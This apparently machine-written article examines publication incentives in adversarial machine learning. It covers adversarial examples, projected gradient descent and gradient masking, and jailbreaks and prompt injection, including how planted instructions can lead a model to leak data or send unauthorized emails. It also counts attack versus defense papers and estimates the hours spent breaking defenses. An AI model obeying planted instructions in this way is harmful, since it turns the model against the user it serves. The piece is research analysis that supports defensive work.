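# Publication incentives and the culture of breaking other researchers' defenses

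## What it means to propose a defense and to break one

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how machine learning models behave when someone is trying to make them fail. An attack paper presents a way to make models fail, and a defense paper presents a method to prevent such failures, detect them or limit how often they can happen. Researchers break a defense when they show that it fails under the conditions in which its authors said it would hold. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) observed in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a set of guidelines for testing defenses, that most defense papers are soon shown to be wrong.

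### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has designed to make a model err. Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy published the standard illustration in 2014, and David Evans reproduces it in his slides *Can Machine Learning Ever Be Trustworthy?* (2018). An image classifier, a program that assigns a label to a picture, labels a photograph of a panda "panda". After the researchers alter the pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice, the classifier labels the picture "gibbon".

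An attacker who has the network can find such a picture by computing the gradient, which gives, for every pixel, the direction of change that most increases the network's error. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known procedure, projected gradient descent. It starts from a slightly randomized copy of the image, moves every pixel a small step in the direction that increases the error, pulls back any pixel that has changed too much from the original, and repeats the last two steps.

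Researchers have to define "too far", because an attacker who could change anything could replace the panda with a picture of a gibbon. Let x be the original image, y its correct label and f the classifier. A changed image x′ is an adversarial example if D(x, x′) ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y, where D measures the distance between the two images and ε is a small number that the researchers fix in advance. Under one common choice of D, no pixel may change by more than ε.

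The usual score for an image defense is robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the classifier still labels correctly while under attack. An image should count as a success only if the classifier labels every permitted variation of it correctly. Checking every variation is infeasible for most networks, so researchers run an attack and count the images that survive it. The published figure is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and a better attack can lower it. Nicholas Carlini, who has helped to break many published defenses, illustrates this in his talk *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples* by comparing short programs for an ordinary accuracy test and a robustness test. They are identical except that the second replaces the test images with the output of an attack, so a weak attack produces a misleadingly high score.

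### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

Language models have the same weakness, which attackers exploit through text. In a jailbreak, a user gets the model to do what its developer forbade, such as giving out dangerous information. In a prompt injection, someone else attacks the user by planting instructions in a web page, email or file that the model reads on the user's behalf, and the model follows them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) lists the likely damage as leaked private data, deleted or altered files, and emails that the user never authorized.

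Proposing a jailbreak defense means claiming that the model will keep refusing harmful requests whatever the user types, and proposing a prompt-injection defense means claiming that it will stick to the user's task whatever the planted text contains. Some defenses are very simple, such as Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the request does not get lost. Others retrain the model on known attacks. Researchers score defenses by attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the outcome they wanted, so a good defense has a low score, whereas on robust accuracy it would have a high one. There is usually no counterpart to ε. The attacker can write more or less anything, and small changes of wording can shift a model's behavior in ways that are hard to predict.

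### Threat models and what the attacker knows

A claim of robustness means little without a threat model, which states what kind of attacker the defense is meant to withstand. Carlini and colleagues ask that it cover the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Goals can be broad, such as causing any wrong label, or narrow. The maker of a malware detector, for example, cares when a malicious program passes as harmless but hardly at all about the reverse. Capabilities include the size of ε, or which part of a language model's input the attacker controls.

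The basic division in attacker knowledge is between white-box access, in which the attacker has the model and all its internal parameters, and black-box access, in which the attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. Nasr and colleagues further divide black-box access by whether the attacker sees the scores the model gives to each possible output or only the final text.

Carlini and colleagues defend the threat model on scientific as well as practical grounds, because without one nobody can say what result would contradict the claim made for a defense. The threat model also limits which attacks count as breaking the defense. Suppose researchers claim their defense is robust to changes of up to 1.5 in L2 distance, which is the straight-line distance between two images treated as lists of numbers. Someone who defeats it using a different measure of distance has learned something useful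 about its limits but has not broken it, because the researchers never claimed it would resist that attack.

Defenses are almost always expected to follow Kerckhoffs's principle, an 1883 rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows how it works. Designs leak, and others can work them out, so a defender should not rely on hiding them. The principle does permit small secrets, such as an encryption key. Carlini and colleagues require that the defender can easily replace the secret if it leaks, and that an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Fresh random noise for every input meets these conditions, but a fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the output they expected from the one they got.

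An attacker who knows how a defense works will use that knowledge. An adaptive attack is designed with that knowledge to defeat a particular defense. A static test set, by contrast, is a fixed collection of old attacks that researchers reuse without adjusting them to the defense. Those attacks worked against older systems, so surviving them is little evidence that a defense would withstand what a determined attacker would try next. Adaptive attacks are now the accepted standard for image classifiers, but *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) still broke thirteen defenses that researchers had tried to test with them. Nasr and colleagues, who broke twelve language-model defenses, found that work on language models had largely returned to static test sets and generic algorithms.

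Adaptive attacks on image classifiers and on language models work differently. To attack an image classifier, a person typically works out what the defense does and then writes a program that finds bad inputs with little compute and far better than any human could by hand. Automated attacks on language models are slow and need much more compute, and skilled people still routinely do better than these programs by trial and error. In that respect language models resemble the rest of computer security, where new attacks come mainly from human ingenuity.

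Gradient masking shows why knowledge of a defense's design matters. Some defenses scramble or flatten the gradient, for example by adding a processing step through which no useful gradient passes. Projected gradient descent then fails to find adversarial inputs, so measured robust accuracy is high even though those inputs still exist. An attacker who understands this can estimate the missing gradient by querying the model many times, or craft an adversarial image on a similar undefended model and use it against the defended one. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defenses from one year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, and found that seven relied on a form of this effect.

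Eykholt and colleagues argue that the usual threat model gives attackers too much. A deployed model is a small part of a larger system with passwords, logs and monitoring, and the threat model leaves these out. Their example is a published attack on software that flags improper access to hospital records. The attacker is a doctor or nurse who somehow has white-box access to the detector and knows at least 30% of a week's access log. That is about 24,700 requests, whereas they estimate that a physician working seven days a week would see about 140.

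The criticism of that paper is fair, but it is weaker as an objection to white-box testing in general, because a defense that withstands an attacker with full knowledge also withstands one with less, while the reverse does not hold. Researchers who think the standard attacker is unrealistic can also state a narrower threat model, and a break would then have to stay within it. Reviewers may not, however, consider the narrower claim worth publishing.

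### Why tests can refute a defense and never prove it

A researcher who proposes a defense claims that the model will keep behaving correctly under every attack within the threat model. Breaking the defense means refuting that claim, which takes only one working attack within the threat model. No number of failed attacks can prove the claim, since the next one might work. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" for this reason.

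Most published claims are weaker than "all". Authors report that some percentage of images survive, and an attack breaks the defense if it pushes that percentage well below the reported figure. Researchers can argue about how far it has to fall, but the asymmetry is the same.

Ordinary testing helps little here. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure, whereas an attacker searches for the failure directly. When an attack finds nothing, either the defense works or the person running the attack made a mistake. Carlini and colleagues say that the reason is very often a mistake, and that such mistakes are hard to catch. They ask authors who have worked hard on a defense to try as hard as they can to break it, which is difficult to do with a submission deadline.

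Only a proof can establish a "for all" claim. A certified defense comes with a mathematical proof that no change within the permitted distance will alter the model's answer. Evans's slides give an example with 1,000 small test images of handwritten digits. For 970 of them, his group's method verified that no adversarial input within the chosen bound could get past the defense undetected. Another 17 were vulnerable, and the model mislabeled the remaining 13 without any attack.

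The proof is conclusive for those 970 images, but it doesn't cover the other images that users will supply, or attackers who rotate an image instead of adjusting its pixels. Carlini and colleagues add that the methods mostly suit networks designed with the proof in mind. They also say that, as of 2019, the best uncertified defenses often seemed far more robust than certified ones, based on estimates that had no proof behind them.

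### What counts as broken elsewhere

Other fields that deal with attackers hold defenses to very different standards. Carlini gives rough numbers for these standards in his talk and credits the comparison to Evans. The last two columns below come from Evans's version in his 2018 keynote, *Is "adversarial examples" an Adversarial Example?*

| Field | Success rate a good defense allows | Broken if attacks succeed at | How the field describes attackers | Proofs |
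|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 2⁻¹²⁸ | 2⁻¹²⁷ | Unlimited computing power, or a stated bound on it | Required |
| Systems security | 2⁻³² | 2⁻²⁰ | Capabilities, motives, rationality | Common |
| Machine learning | 2⁻¹ | 2⁰ | White-box or black-box | Some progress |

In cryptography, a scheme counts as secure if an attack has about one chance in 3.4 × 10³⁸ of succeeding, and cryptographers would regard a doubling of that chance as a break. In systems security, which protects things like operating systems and networks, a defense counts as secure if the chance is one in four billion and broken if it is about one in a million. A machine learning defense is considered good if attacks succeed half the time, and broken if they always succeed. These numbers come from a talk slide and nobody measured them, but the gap between the fields is so wide that the precise values hardly matter.

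The "required" in the table needs some qualification. In The Cognitive Revolution's *The Adversarial Mind*, a podcast interview, Carlini points out that AES, a widely used cipher, has no general proof of security. Its designers could show that it resists particular known kinds of attack, but trust in it otherwise rests on some twenty years in which cryptographers attacked designs of this type and repaired the flaws they found. So a field can arrive at a trustworthy design by repeatedly breaking and repairing its work, without a complete theory. Carlini thinks this will be harder in machine learning, because a model has to be useful first, while a cipher only has to resist attack.

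### How a defense gets published

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, whereas researchers in most sciences publish mainly in journals. The main machine learning conferences are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Papers on attacks and defenses appear there and at security conferences such as USENIX Security and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that the conference accepted 5,290 of 21,575 valid submissions to its main track, or 24.52%.

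Reviewers are volunteers, and many have their own papers under review in the same round. They bid on the papers they would like to review. Under the NeurIPS *Main Track Handbook* (2026), reviewers do not learn who wrote the papers. The main text of a paper can be up to nine pages long. The handbook encourages authors to submit their code but does not require it.

In 2026, reviewers had from May 29 to June 25 to review papers, according to the NeurIPS reviewing guidelines (2026). Authors saw the reviews on July 22 and had until July 27 to reply, and discussion continued for another week. An area chair, a more senior researcher who oversees a batch of papers, weighs the reviews and the reply and recommends whether to accept the paper. NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026) says the judgment of these area chairs "largely determines our program".

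This schedule leaves little time to test a claim about all possible attacks. A reviewer who suspects that a stronger attack would succeed has four weeks, alongside a job and several other papers, to work out what that attack might be. Authors asked for one more attack have a few days to build it, run it and write it up. Eykholt and colleagues say that such experiments seldom get done in time and that the suspicion alone often leads to rejection. Acceptance is some evidence that a defense is good but very weak evidence that nobody can break it, because it means only that a few busy reviewers were persuaded.

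Doctoral students need accepted papers to graduate and find a job. The committees that hire, promote and award grants can rarely check a result themselves, so they rely on the venue's reputation. This account rests more on common knowledge in the profession than on measurement. Researchers get credit for a defense when the paper is accepted, and a break usually comes later, if anyone attempts one.

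## Choosing between attack and defense work: what the paper counts show

In the published counts, attack papers far outnumber defense papers at security and computer vision conferences, while NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR have slightly more defenses. These counts cover only accepted papers, so they don't show whether venues prefer attacks or defenses. Separate acceptance rates for the two would be more useful to a student who needs accepted papers, but there is little evidence on them.

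### Counting the papers that surveys cite

The largest count is by Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*. Zhang took 16 surveys of areas of security research, of the kind usually titled "SoK" (systematization of knowledge), and labeled each work they cite by its main contribution. A paper counted as an attack if it mainly found, improved or evaluated a way to exploit a weakness, and as a defense if it mainly prevented, detected, reduced or certified against one. Zhang usually chose the label from the paper's title and the survey's description of it, and used the abstract for unclear cases. Benchmarks, datasets, other surveys and papers with no dominant contribution went into a third group, which the analysis leaves out. After removing duplicates, Zhang counted 644 attack papers and 518 defense papers, or 1.24 attack papers for every defense paper.

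The count includes more than papers on adversarial examples and jailbreaks. Many of the papers concern privacy, such as membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Others concern copying a model without permission. Some of the labels are debatable. For example, tools that help people evade facial recognition count as attacks because they defeat a model, although the people who use them are protecting themselves. Zhang doesn't measure how often a second person would have chosen the same labels.

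The ratio depends heavily on which surveys are included. Zhang lists each survey's counts before duplicates are removed, and they total 787 attack papers and 563 defense papers. The ratios in the rest of this table are recalculated from the same list.

| Surveys included | Attack papers | Defense papers | Attacks per defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 | 787 | 563 | 1.40 |
| Without the survey of certified robustness | 768 | 401 | 1.92 |
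| Without the survey of black-box attacks | 615 | 558 | 1.10 |
| Without either of them | 596 | 396 | 1.51 |
| All 16, with the labels swapped for facial recognition | 752 | 598 | 1.26 |

The survey of certified robustness cites 162 defense papers and 19 attack papers. The survey of black-box attacks cites 172 attack papers and 5 defense papers. Leaving out one of these surveys brings the overall ratio between attack and defense papers close to even, and leaving out the other raises it to almost two to one. Leaving out any other single survey keeps the ratio between 1.31 and 1.49.

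The direction of the imbalance is more consistent than its size. Zhang writes that 11 of the 16 surveys cite more attack papers than defense papers, but the table shows 12. The median survey cites about 1.8 attack papers per defense paper. Removing papers duplicated across surveys lowers the overall ratio because about 18% of the attack entries were repeats, compared with 8% of the defense entries.

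Much of the variation comes from what each survey set out to cover. As Zhang points out, the most attack-heavy surveys are each about one class of attack, and most of the defense-heavy ones are about a defensive method. But surveys of the same subject also differ. The wider collection includes four surveys on jailbreaks, all from 2024 to 2026, with attack-to-defense ratios of 0.60, 0.81, 1.77 and 5.13. The lowest comes from a survey of guardrails, which are filters placed around a language model, so its lean toward defense is expected. The other three set out to cover both attacks and defenses, yet they range from slightly more defenses to five times as many attacks. These surveys could therefore be cited either for or against the claim that jailbreak research neglects defense.

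Zhang looked at another group of surveys, 21 according to the text and 24 according to the table. The paper gives a ratio of attacks to defenses for 15 of these, with a mean of 2.15. Most of the difference between this figure and 1.24 comes from averaging the surveys' ratios. If one survey cites four attacks for every defense and another of the same size cites four defenses for every attack, they cite equal numbers of each overall, but the mean of their ratios, 4 and 0.25, is 2.13. Adding up the papers in the 15 surveys instead gives 627 attacks and 374 defenses, a ratio of 1.68.

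The 15 also leave out a survey of machine unlearning (making a trained model forget particular data), even though the table has both counts for it. That survey cites 14 attack papers and 68 defense papers. Including it lowers the mean to 2.03 and the pooled ratio to 1.45, close to the 1.40 from the systematization papers. Overall, surveys of AI security in both collections cite roughly three attack papers for every two defense papers.

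The gap between attack and defense paper counts opened around 2016 and was widest in 2021. It appears to narrow after 2022, but Zhang warns against reading much into this, because surveys take time to write and so cite few recent papers.

### Security venues and machine learning venues

The split by venue is more useful than the total for someone deciding where to send a paper. Zhang found 189 attack papers and 90 defense papers from security venues, a ratio of 2.10, and 332 attack papers and 297 defense papers from AI venues, a ratio of 1.12. If these figures count each paper once, attack papers outnumber defense papers by 126 overall, and security venues account for 99 of that difference, though they published only about a quarter of the papers.

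| Type of conference | Attacks per defense among the cited papers |
|---|---|
| Security | USENIX Security 3.50, IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy 3.00, NDSS 2.33, ACM CCS 1.95 |
| Machine learning and general AI | ICLR 0.95, ICML 0.84, NeurIPS 0.82, AAAI 0.71 |
| Computer vision | CVPR 4.64, ICCV 10.00, ECCV 17.00 |

Zhang takes the agreement among the four security conferences as a sign that the whole security community favors attacks, since no single program committee could have produced it. This is plausible because security researchers are trained to find flaws that designers missed, and a paper reporting such a flaw fits the venue's traditions. The vision conferences favor attacks even more, which Zhang attributes to the long influence of adversarial examples in that field, where attacks became a standard way to test models and defenses struggled to gain credibility.

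But the two surveys that move the overall ratio may also explain part of this pattern. Work on certified robustness appears largely at machine learning conferences, so the 162 defense papers from one survey could explain much of the lean toward defense at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Black-box attacks on image classifiers are a natural subject for vision conferences, so the 172 attack papers from the other survey could have inflated the ratios there. Some of the counts may also be small. ECCV's ratio of 17.00, for example, could come from 17 attack papers and one defense paper. Recomputing the venue ratios from Zhang's published data without each of these surveys would show how much of the pattern remains.

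Near parity at a machine learning venue is also weak evidence of how well defense research is going, because a defense paper still counts after someone breaks the defense. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine ICLR defenses and broke seven of them. A tally like this one counts it as one attack paper and still counts all nine defenses.

Eykholt and colleagues instead counted papers accepted in 2023 by two security conferences, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy and USENIX Security. Among those about evasion, the field's term for attacks that use adversarial examples, they found 21 attack papers and 4 defense papers. This count doesn't depend on which papers a survey author chose to cite, and it shows the same lean toward attack papers that Zhang found at these conferences.

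The count covers only one year, two conferences and one kind of attack. Relabeling two attack papers as defenses would lower the ratio from 5.25 to 3.17, and Eykholt and colleagues don't explain how they labeled papers that contain both. They also use the figure to support their argument that the field treats defenses too harshly. Even so, a gap of 21 to 4 is probably not an accident. Given these numbers, a student who opened the proceedings of either conference would reasonably conclude that it mostly publishes attacks.

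### Why these counts are not acceptance rates

To conclude that reviewers prefer attacks, we would also need to know how many papers of each kind were submitted. The same 21 published attack papers and 4 published defense papers could result from very different acceptance rates. If authors had submitted 105 attacks and 20 defenses, reviewers would have accepted 20% of each. With 84 attacks and 40 defenses submitted, the rates would be 25% and 10%, and a student would have a much better chance of acceptance with an attack. With 210 attacks and 20 defenses, the rates would be 10% and 20%, and reviewers would be favoring defenses even though most published papers were attacks. The citation count is even less direct evidence of reviewers' preferences, since a paper has to be published, or at least posted online, and then noticed by a survey's author.

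Eykholt and colleagues argue that the difference between attack and defense papers arises at acceptance. They say so many defenses have been broken that reviewers have become skeptical and now expect a new defense to be almost perfect, while judging attacks more leniently. They cite two defense papers that ICLR 2020 rejected as examples. ICLR rejected roughly 1,900 submissions that year, so these two can illustrate how such a rejection happens, but they cannot establish how often it happens or whether attack papers fared better.

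The closest thing to an acceptance rate by type of paper also comes from ICLR, which runs its reviewing on OpenReview, a website where anyone can read the submissions, reviews and decisions. *What Have We Learned from OpenReview?* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2021) grouped the 2,558 submissions to ICLR 2020 by the words in their titles, abstracts and keywords. Of the 99 resulting clusters, some of them nested inside others, "Black-Box Adversarial Attacks" had the highest acceptance rate, at 53.33%, compared with 26.5% for the conference as a whole.

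That is weaker support for choosing an attack project than it appears. Wang and colleagues don't state how many papers the cluster contained. A rate of 53.33% is 8 out of every 15, so the cluster could be as small as 15 papers. If each of 15 submissions had the conference's average chance, eight or more would get in about one time in 40. This cluster was the best of 99, and at least one of that many was likely to do this well by luck. Grouping by wording also puts a paper about defending against black-box attacks close to a paper about carrying them out.

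In the same analysis, Wang and colleagues numbered their clusters from highest to lowest acceptance rate, and adversarial machine learning as a whole is number 31. It falls between reinforcement learning (number 20, 31.58%) and a cluster on the language model BERT (number 38, 27.27%), so the field did slightly better than the average submission that year. The researchers report no rate for defenses alone.

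Tran, Valtchanov and colleagues (2020), in *An Open Review of OpenReview*, sorted submissions to the same conference by topic using keyword lists. Their "adversarial ML" topic includes any paper containing a phrase such as "adversarial attack", "backdoor" or "adversarial training". Nearly every defense paper mentions the attacks it is meant to stop, so a rate for this topic combines attack and defense papers. To separate them, someone has to read at least the abstracts, as Zhang did for the cited papers.

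### What data would answer the question

The missing study would label every submission to a conference as attack, defense or neither, without looking at the decision, and then compare acceptance rates. ICLR is currently the obvious place to do it because, according to *PaperScorer* (2026), a study of how predictable acceptance is, ICLR publishes both accepted and rejected submissions on OpenReview, while NeurIPS, ICML and COLM, a conference on language models, publish only accepted ones. Security conferences, where the imbalance among published papers is large, don't publish rejected submissions, so an outsider could not repeat the study there. Their program chairs could, and would need to release only the numbers of attack and defense papers submitted and accepted.

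ICLR probably has enough submissions to reveal a large difference between the acceptance rates of attack and defense papers. *The AI Review Lottery* (2024) collected 23,959 submissions from 2018 to 2024, with yearly acceptance rates between 24.3% and 36.0%. Suppose the true rates were 27% for defenses and 37% for attacks. By the standard formula, a study would need about 340 submissions of each type to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap. For a five-point gap, it would need about 1,300 of each, which might require data from most of those years. Because acceptance rates vary from year to year, the study would have to compare papers submitted in the same year. Otherwise, a large number of defense papers in a strict year would look like bias against defenses.

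Researchers have already used the necessary methods on other questions. *Association between author metadata and acceptance* (2022) compared ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2022 after matching them on topic and other characteristics, so that differences in subject would not be mistaken for an effect of who the authors were. One of its topic groups combines deep learning, robustness and adversarial examples, and the matched comparison has 164 papers from that group on each side. Researchers could use the same approach to match an attack paper with a defense paper from the same year, on the same kind of model, by authors with similar records.

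Tran and colleagues instead predicted the area chair's decision from the average reviewer score, then checked whether another fact about the paper improved the prediction. Having an author from one of the ten top-ranked universities raised the predicted chance of acceptance as much as an extra 0.15 points in the average score. The same method could test whether area chairs favor attack papers over defense papers with equal scores, by replacing the university with the paper's type. It would miss any preference already reflected in the reviewers' scores.

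Even a clean comparison of acceptance rates could mislead, because authors who expect harsh treatment may submit a defense only when it is unusually good and drop the rest or send them elsewhere. Defense papers could then have the same acceptance rate as attack papers while meeting a higher standard. To rule this out, a study would need an independent measure of quality, and the usual candidates are poor. Citations, for instance, rise with acceptance itself, and Tran and colleagues found that among accepted posters, citations correlated only weakly with reviewer scores (0.17).

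### What reviewers say they look for

Interviews with reviewers give some reason to expect attack papers to have an advantage, at least at security venues. For *Flawed, but like democracy we don't have a better system*, Soneji, Kokulu and colleagues (2022) interviewed 21 people who had served on the program committees of leading security conferences. When asked how they evaluate papers, 19 mentioned novelty. Correctness came next, with nine, and only three mentioned practicality. One interviewee gave a new attack as an example of the novelty they look for.

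Zhang argues that novelty is easier to achieve with attacks. Every newly released language model is a new target, and showing that it fails in some way nobody has reported can be enough for a paper. A defense has to be new and also survive adaptive attacks. If reviewers weigh novelty as heavily as the interviews suggest, this would help attack papers even if no reviewer preferred attacks as such.

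The same reviewers were far more specific about what makes them reject a paper. Soneji and colleagues counted 16 criteria for judging a paper and 52 "red flags" that could lead to rejection, including claiming too much, running too few experiments and evaluating under conditions that suit the method. Defense papers probably face more of these objections, because a reviewer can always name an attack that the paper did not test. Attack papers can have the same faults, however, and a reviewer who knows the field will notice when an attack works only on an easy target.

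These interviews covered security papers of every kind, from cryptography to malware, and the authors did not set out to compare attacks with defenses. They took place between November 2019 and March 2020, before jailbreaks and prompt injection became research topics. Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2026) have since analyzed the calls for papers and review forms of the four top security conferences and interviewed 20 researchers, but they were studying research ethics. Analyzing the same documents could show whether the conferences tell reviewers to expect more of defense papers than of attack papers.

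Awards would be another sign of what a field values. Zhang writes that attack work is often "more publicly rewarded", but the paper's data don't include awards or acceptance decisions. A count of prizes would also have the same problem as a count of papers. If a conference publishes five attack papers for every defense paper, attacks should win most of its awards in this area even when the jury has no preference. The prizes therefore have to be compared with the number of eligible papers of each type. Conferences also give few awards, most of them for work on other subjects, so a firm conclusion would require many years of results.

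Students and their advisers are left to judge from their own experience, which is a poor guide. Six of the 21 reviewers complained to Soneji and colleagues that decisions on middling papers are close to random. Tran and colleagues simulated a second round of reviewing for ICLR 2020 with the same spread of scores, and only 66% of the accepted papers got in again. With this much chance in each decision, three results are too few for a research group to tell whether reviewers dislike defenses, though a group that has had two defenses rejected and one attack accepted may well decide that they do.

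## Estimating the work of building a defense and of breaking it

A student choosing between attack and defense work also has to consider how long each takes. According to the few published figures, building a defense takes between 10 and 400 times as much work as breaking it, though the lower end of that range is more believable. But a paper that breaks defenses usually has to break several, which removes most of the time advantage.

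### A break recorded from start to finish

The most detailed record of a break is Carlini's *Realtime Screen Recording of Breaking a Defense to Adversarial Examples* (2020). The security conference CCS had accepted the defense for its 2020 meeting. Its developers shared their source code with Carlini, who started recording his screen before he opened the code. The recording lasts 147 minutes and 58 seconds and ends with a complete break.

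The defense was a kind of honeypot. It added hidden weak spots to an image classifier during training, so that attack algorithms would exploit them and produce images that a detector could recognize. The detector is measured by its AUC, the chance that it rates a random adversarial image as more suspicious than a random ordinary one. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

| Minutes | What Carlini did | Detector's AUC afterwards |
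|---|---|---|
| 0–26 | Set up code for developing attacks | – |
| 26–59 | Wrote a standard projected gradient descent attack and checked that its results matched the paper's | As published |
| 59–72 | Tuned the attack and slightly changed the quantity it optimizes | 0.40 |
| 74–116 | Made the attack switch between fooling the classifier and evading the detector | 0.25 |
| 116–142 | Adjusted more settings and ran the attack for longer | 0.017 |

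Carlini spent the first 59 minutes preparing and reproducing the original result, without which nobody could trust his later numbers. He needed only 13 more minutes to make the detector do worse than random guessing. He spent the rest of the session turning a partial break into a complete one. He concludes that people "vastly over-estimate the difficulty of breaking published defenses" and that the work is often mechanical.

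Carlini started recording before he had seen the code, so he could not have chosen this session for being quick, although he might not have published a recording of a failure. The bigger problem is that he is far from typical. In his interview with The Cognitive Revolution, he said that papers he co-wrote had probably broken more image-classifier defenses than all other papers combined. He broke another defense, from the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, in "an hour or 2" by comparing it with a mental list of earlier failures. A doctoral student attacking a defense for the first time has no such list and will probably take much longer.

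### The ratio in person-hours

Carlini (2020), in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, reports that he and three colleagues had spent two months breaking thirteen defenses. He also imagines an author who has spent six months building one. He didn't measure that second figure, but six months is a reasonable length for a research project.

If one person builds the defense, working 40 hours a week for 26 weeks, the work takes 1,040 hours. If all four attackers worked full time for their two months, they spent about 1,390 hours in total, or 107 on each defense.

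| Estimate for one break | Hours | Hours of building per hour of breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded session alone | 2.5 | 420 |
| Recorded session plus an assumed 40 hours to write a short paper | 42.5 | 24 |
| Thirteen-defense project, attackers working half time | 53 | 20 |
| Thirteen-defense project, attackers working full time | 107 | 10 |

The ratio of 420 compares a whole project with part of another. Six months of building would include finding the idea, training models, running experiments and writing the paper, whereas the recording covers only the attack. The other rows are fairer comparisons, with ratios between 10 and 24.

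The building estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Every ratio in the table would double if two of the honeypot paper's six authors worked on it full time for six months, and would halve if a defense took one person three months. Even then, building would take about five times as long as breaking.

For someone who needs publications, it is more useful to compare the work per paper. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) write in *AutoAdvExBench* that academics typically don't regard breaking a single defense as a research contribution. They list published attack papers that broke eight, nine, ten and thirteen defenses. On the assumptions above, the paper on thirteen defenses would have taken eight person-months, two more than the imagined defense paper. A researcher who breaks one defense in an afternoon has therefore done perhaps a tenth of the work for an attack paper.

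Attackers take less risk than defenders. They usually learn within days whether an attack works, and they can drop the target if it doesn't. Someone who builds a defense may not learn that it fails until after publishing it.

### What makes a break cheap or expensive

When a defense's code is public, the attacker doesn't have to rebuild the defense from a description. Rebuilding it might introduce mistakes that the original authors could fairly blame for the break. The attacker saves even more time when the flaw is of a known type. In the 2020 project, the defenses failed in much the same ways as defenses broken two years earlier, so the attackers seldom needed a new idea.

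The attacker also needs to succeed only once. Suppose a defense has a robust accuracy of 70%, which is high by the standards of the field. An attacker who can try four different images, each with an independent 30% chance of working, will succeed with at least one of them 76% of the time.

Finally, the attacker usually moves second. Carlini told The Cognitive Revolution that he would struggle to write one attack that worked against every possible defense, but he only has to break the specific defense he is attacking. He can also wait for researchers to learn new techniques, while defenders often cannot change a defense they have published. Data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in a model's training data, can reverse this order. The attacker has to publish the data first, and the developer can then choose a defense before training on it.

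When a defense's code doesn't run, researchers can spend hours on it before they start an attack. For their benchmark, Carlini, Rando and colleagues collected 211 papers that proposed sufficiently different defenses and linked to code. After a few hours of work on each, they could reproduce only 46. The usual obstacles were outdated software libraries and missing instructions, and the researchers stress that these failures do not mean the papers were wrong. If each of the other 165 took three hours, the team spent about 500 hours on defenses it never attacked.

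The time an attack takes to run also matters, because attackers work by trial and error. Carlini estimates that a thorough attack on an image takes a minute or two, and an automated attack on a language model takes an hour or two. Twenty runs in a row would take 20 to 40 minutes for an image classifier and 20 to 40 hours for a language model. Much of that time is spent waiting, and an attacker with enough hardware can run several trials at once, but each mistake still takes longer to discover with a language model.

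Published breaks also understate the average work per break because researchers seldom publish failed attempts. Suppose someone attacks ten defenses, breaks six of them in 20 hours each, and gives up on the other four after 100 hours each. A reader of the published record would conclude that a break takes 20 hours. With the failures included, the attacker spent about 87 hours per successful break. The thirteen-defense project has no failures to leave out, since the team broke every defense it selected. But it selected defenses that looked interesting, so its success rate may not hold for a random sample.

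### Why language models make a convincing break more expensive

Most of these figures come from image classifiers. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, argue that the problems researchers now study in language models are less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate. Their position paper gives no timings, so what follows about the work involved is partly inference.

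A program can quickly check whether an attack on an image classifier produced the wrong label and kept the change within ε. A jailbreak succeeds if the model's output is harmful, and "harmful" has no formal definition. A person without specialist knowledge may be unable to tell whether dangerous-looking instructions would work. Researchers also have to decide which inputs count. If a user supplies a harmful passage and asks the model to repeat it, the output is harmful but reveals nothing new. Some threat models even let the attacker retrain the model, which would make an attack on an image classifier trivial.

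Strong attacks are harder to find for text than for images because text comes in separate units. An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter but can't change a word by a similarly small amount, so gradients give much less guidance. Rando and colleagues describe the resulting search as close to random. Nasr and colleagues add that automated methods need extensive tuning, and they also ran a competition in which about 500 participants looked for attacks by hand. Attackers therefore have to substitute hours of skilled work for computing time. When Carlini advised students who were attacking models designed to resist harmful retraining, lessons from image classifiers still applied, but many of the techniques did not, and the students had to do much more work.

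Researchers then have to show that the attack succeeded. They commonly ask another language model to judge the outputs, and Rando and colleagues identify three problems with this:

- Many judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, even if the answer is harmless.
- The text that fools the defended model may also fool the judge, so a strong attack can look weak.
- A defense can filter outputs with a model similar to the judge, or with the judge itself, and score almost perfectly without being secure.

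A careful attacker needs people to read at least some of the outputs. Testing a defense fairly also means checking that the model is still useful, since a model that refuses everything is safe from jailbreaks. A company may change its closed model without notice, so another researcher who cannot reproduce an attack on it cannot tell whether the original result was wrong or the company has fixed the weakness. Experiments on data poisoning can be unaffordable, because training one large model may cost millions of dollars.

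These difficulties add more work to proving a break than to finding one. A person might find a working jailbreak in an afternoon and then need weeks to show that it works reliably, produces something harmful and defeats the defense as its paper describes it. An attacker can also exploit the vagueness by choosing a lenient judge, which makes a break easy to claim and easy to dispute. Prompt injection is often easier to verify, because a test can record whether the model sent a forbidden email, but building a realistic environment in which it could send one takes a lot of work.

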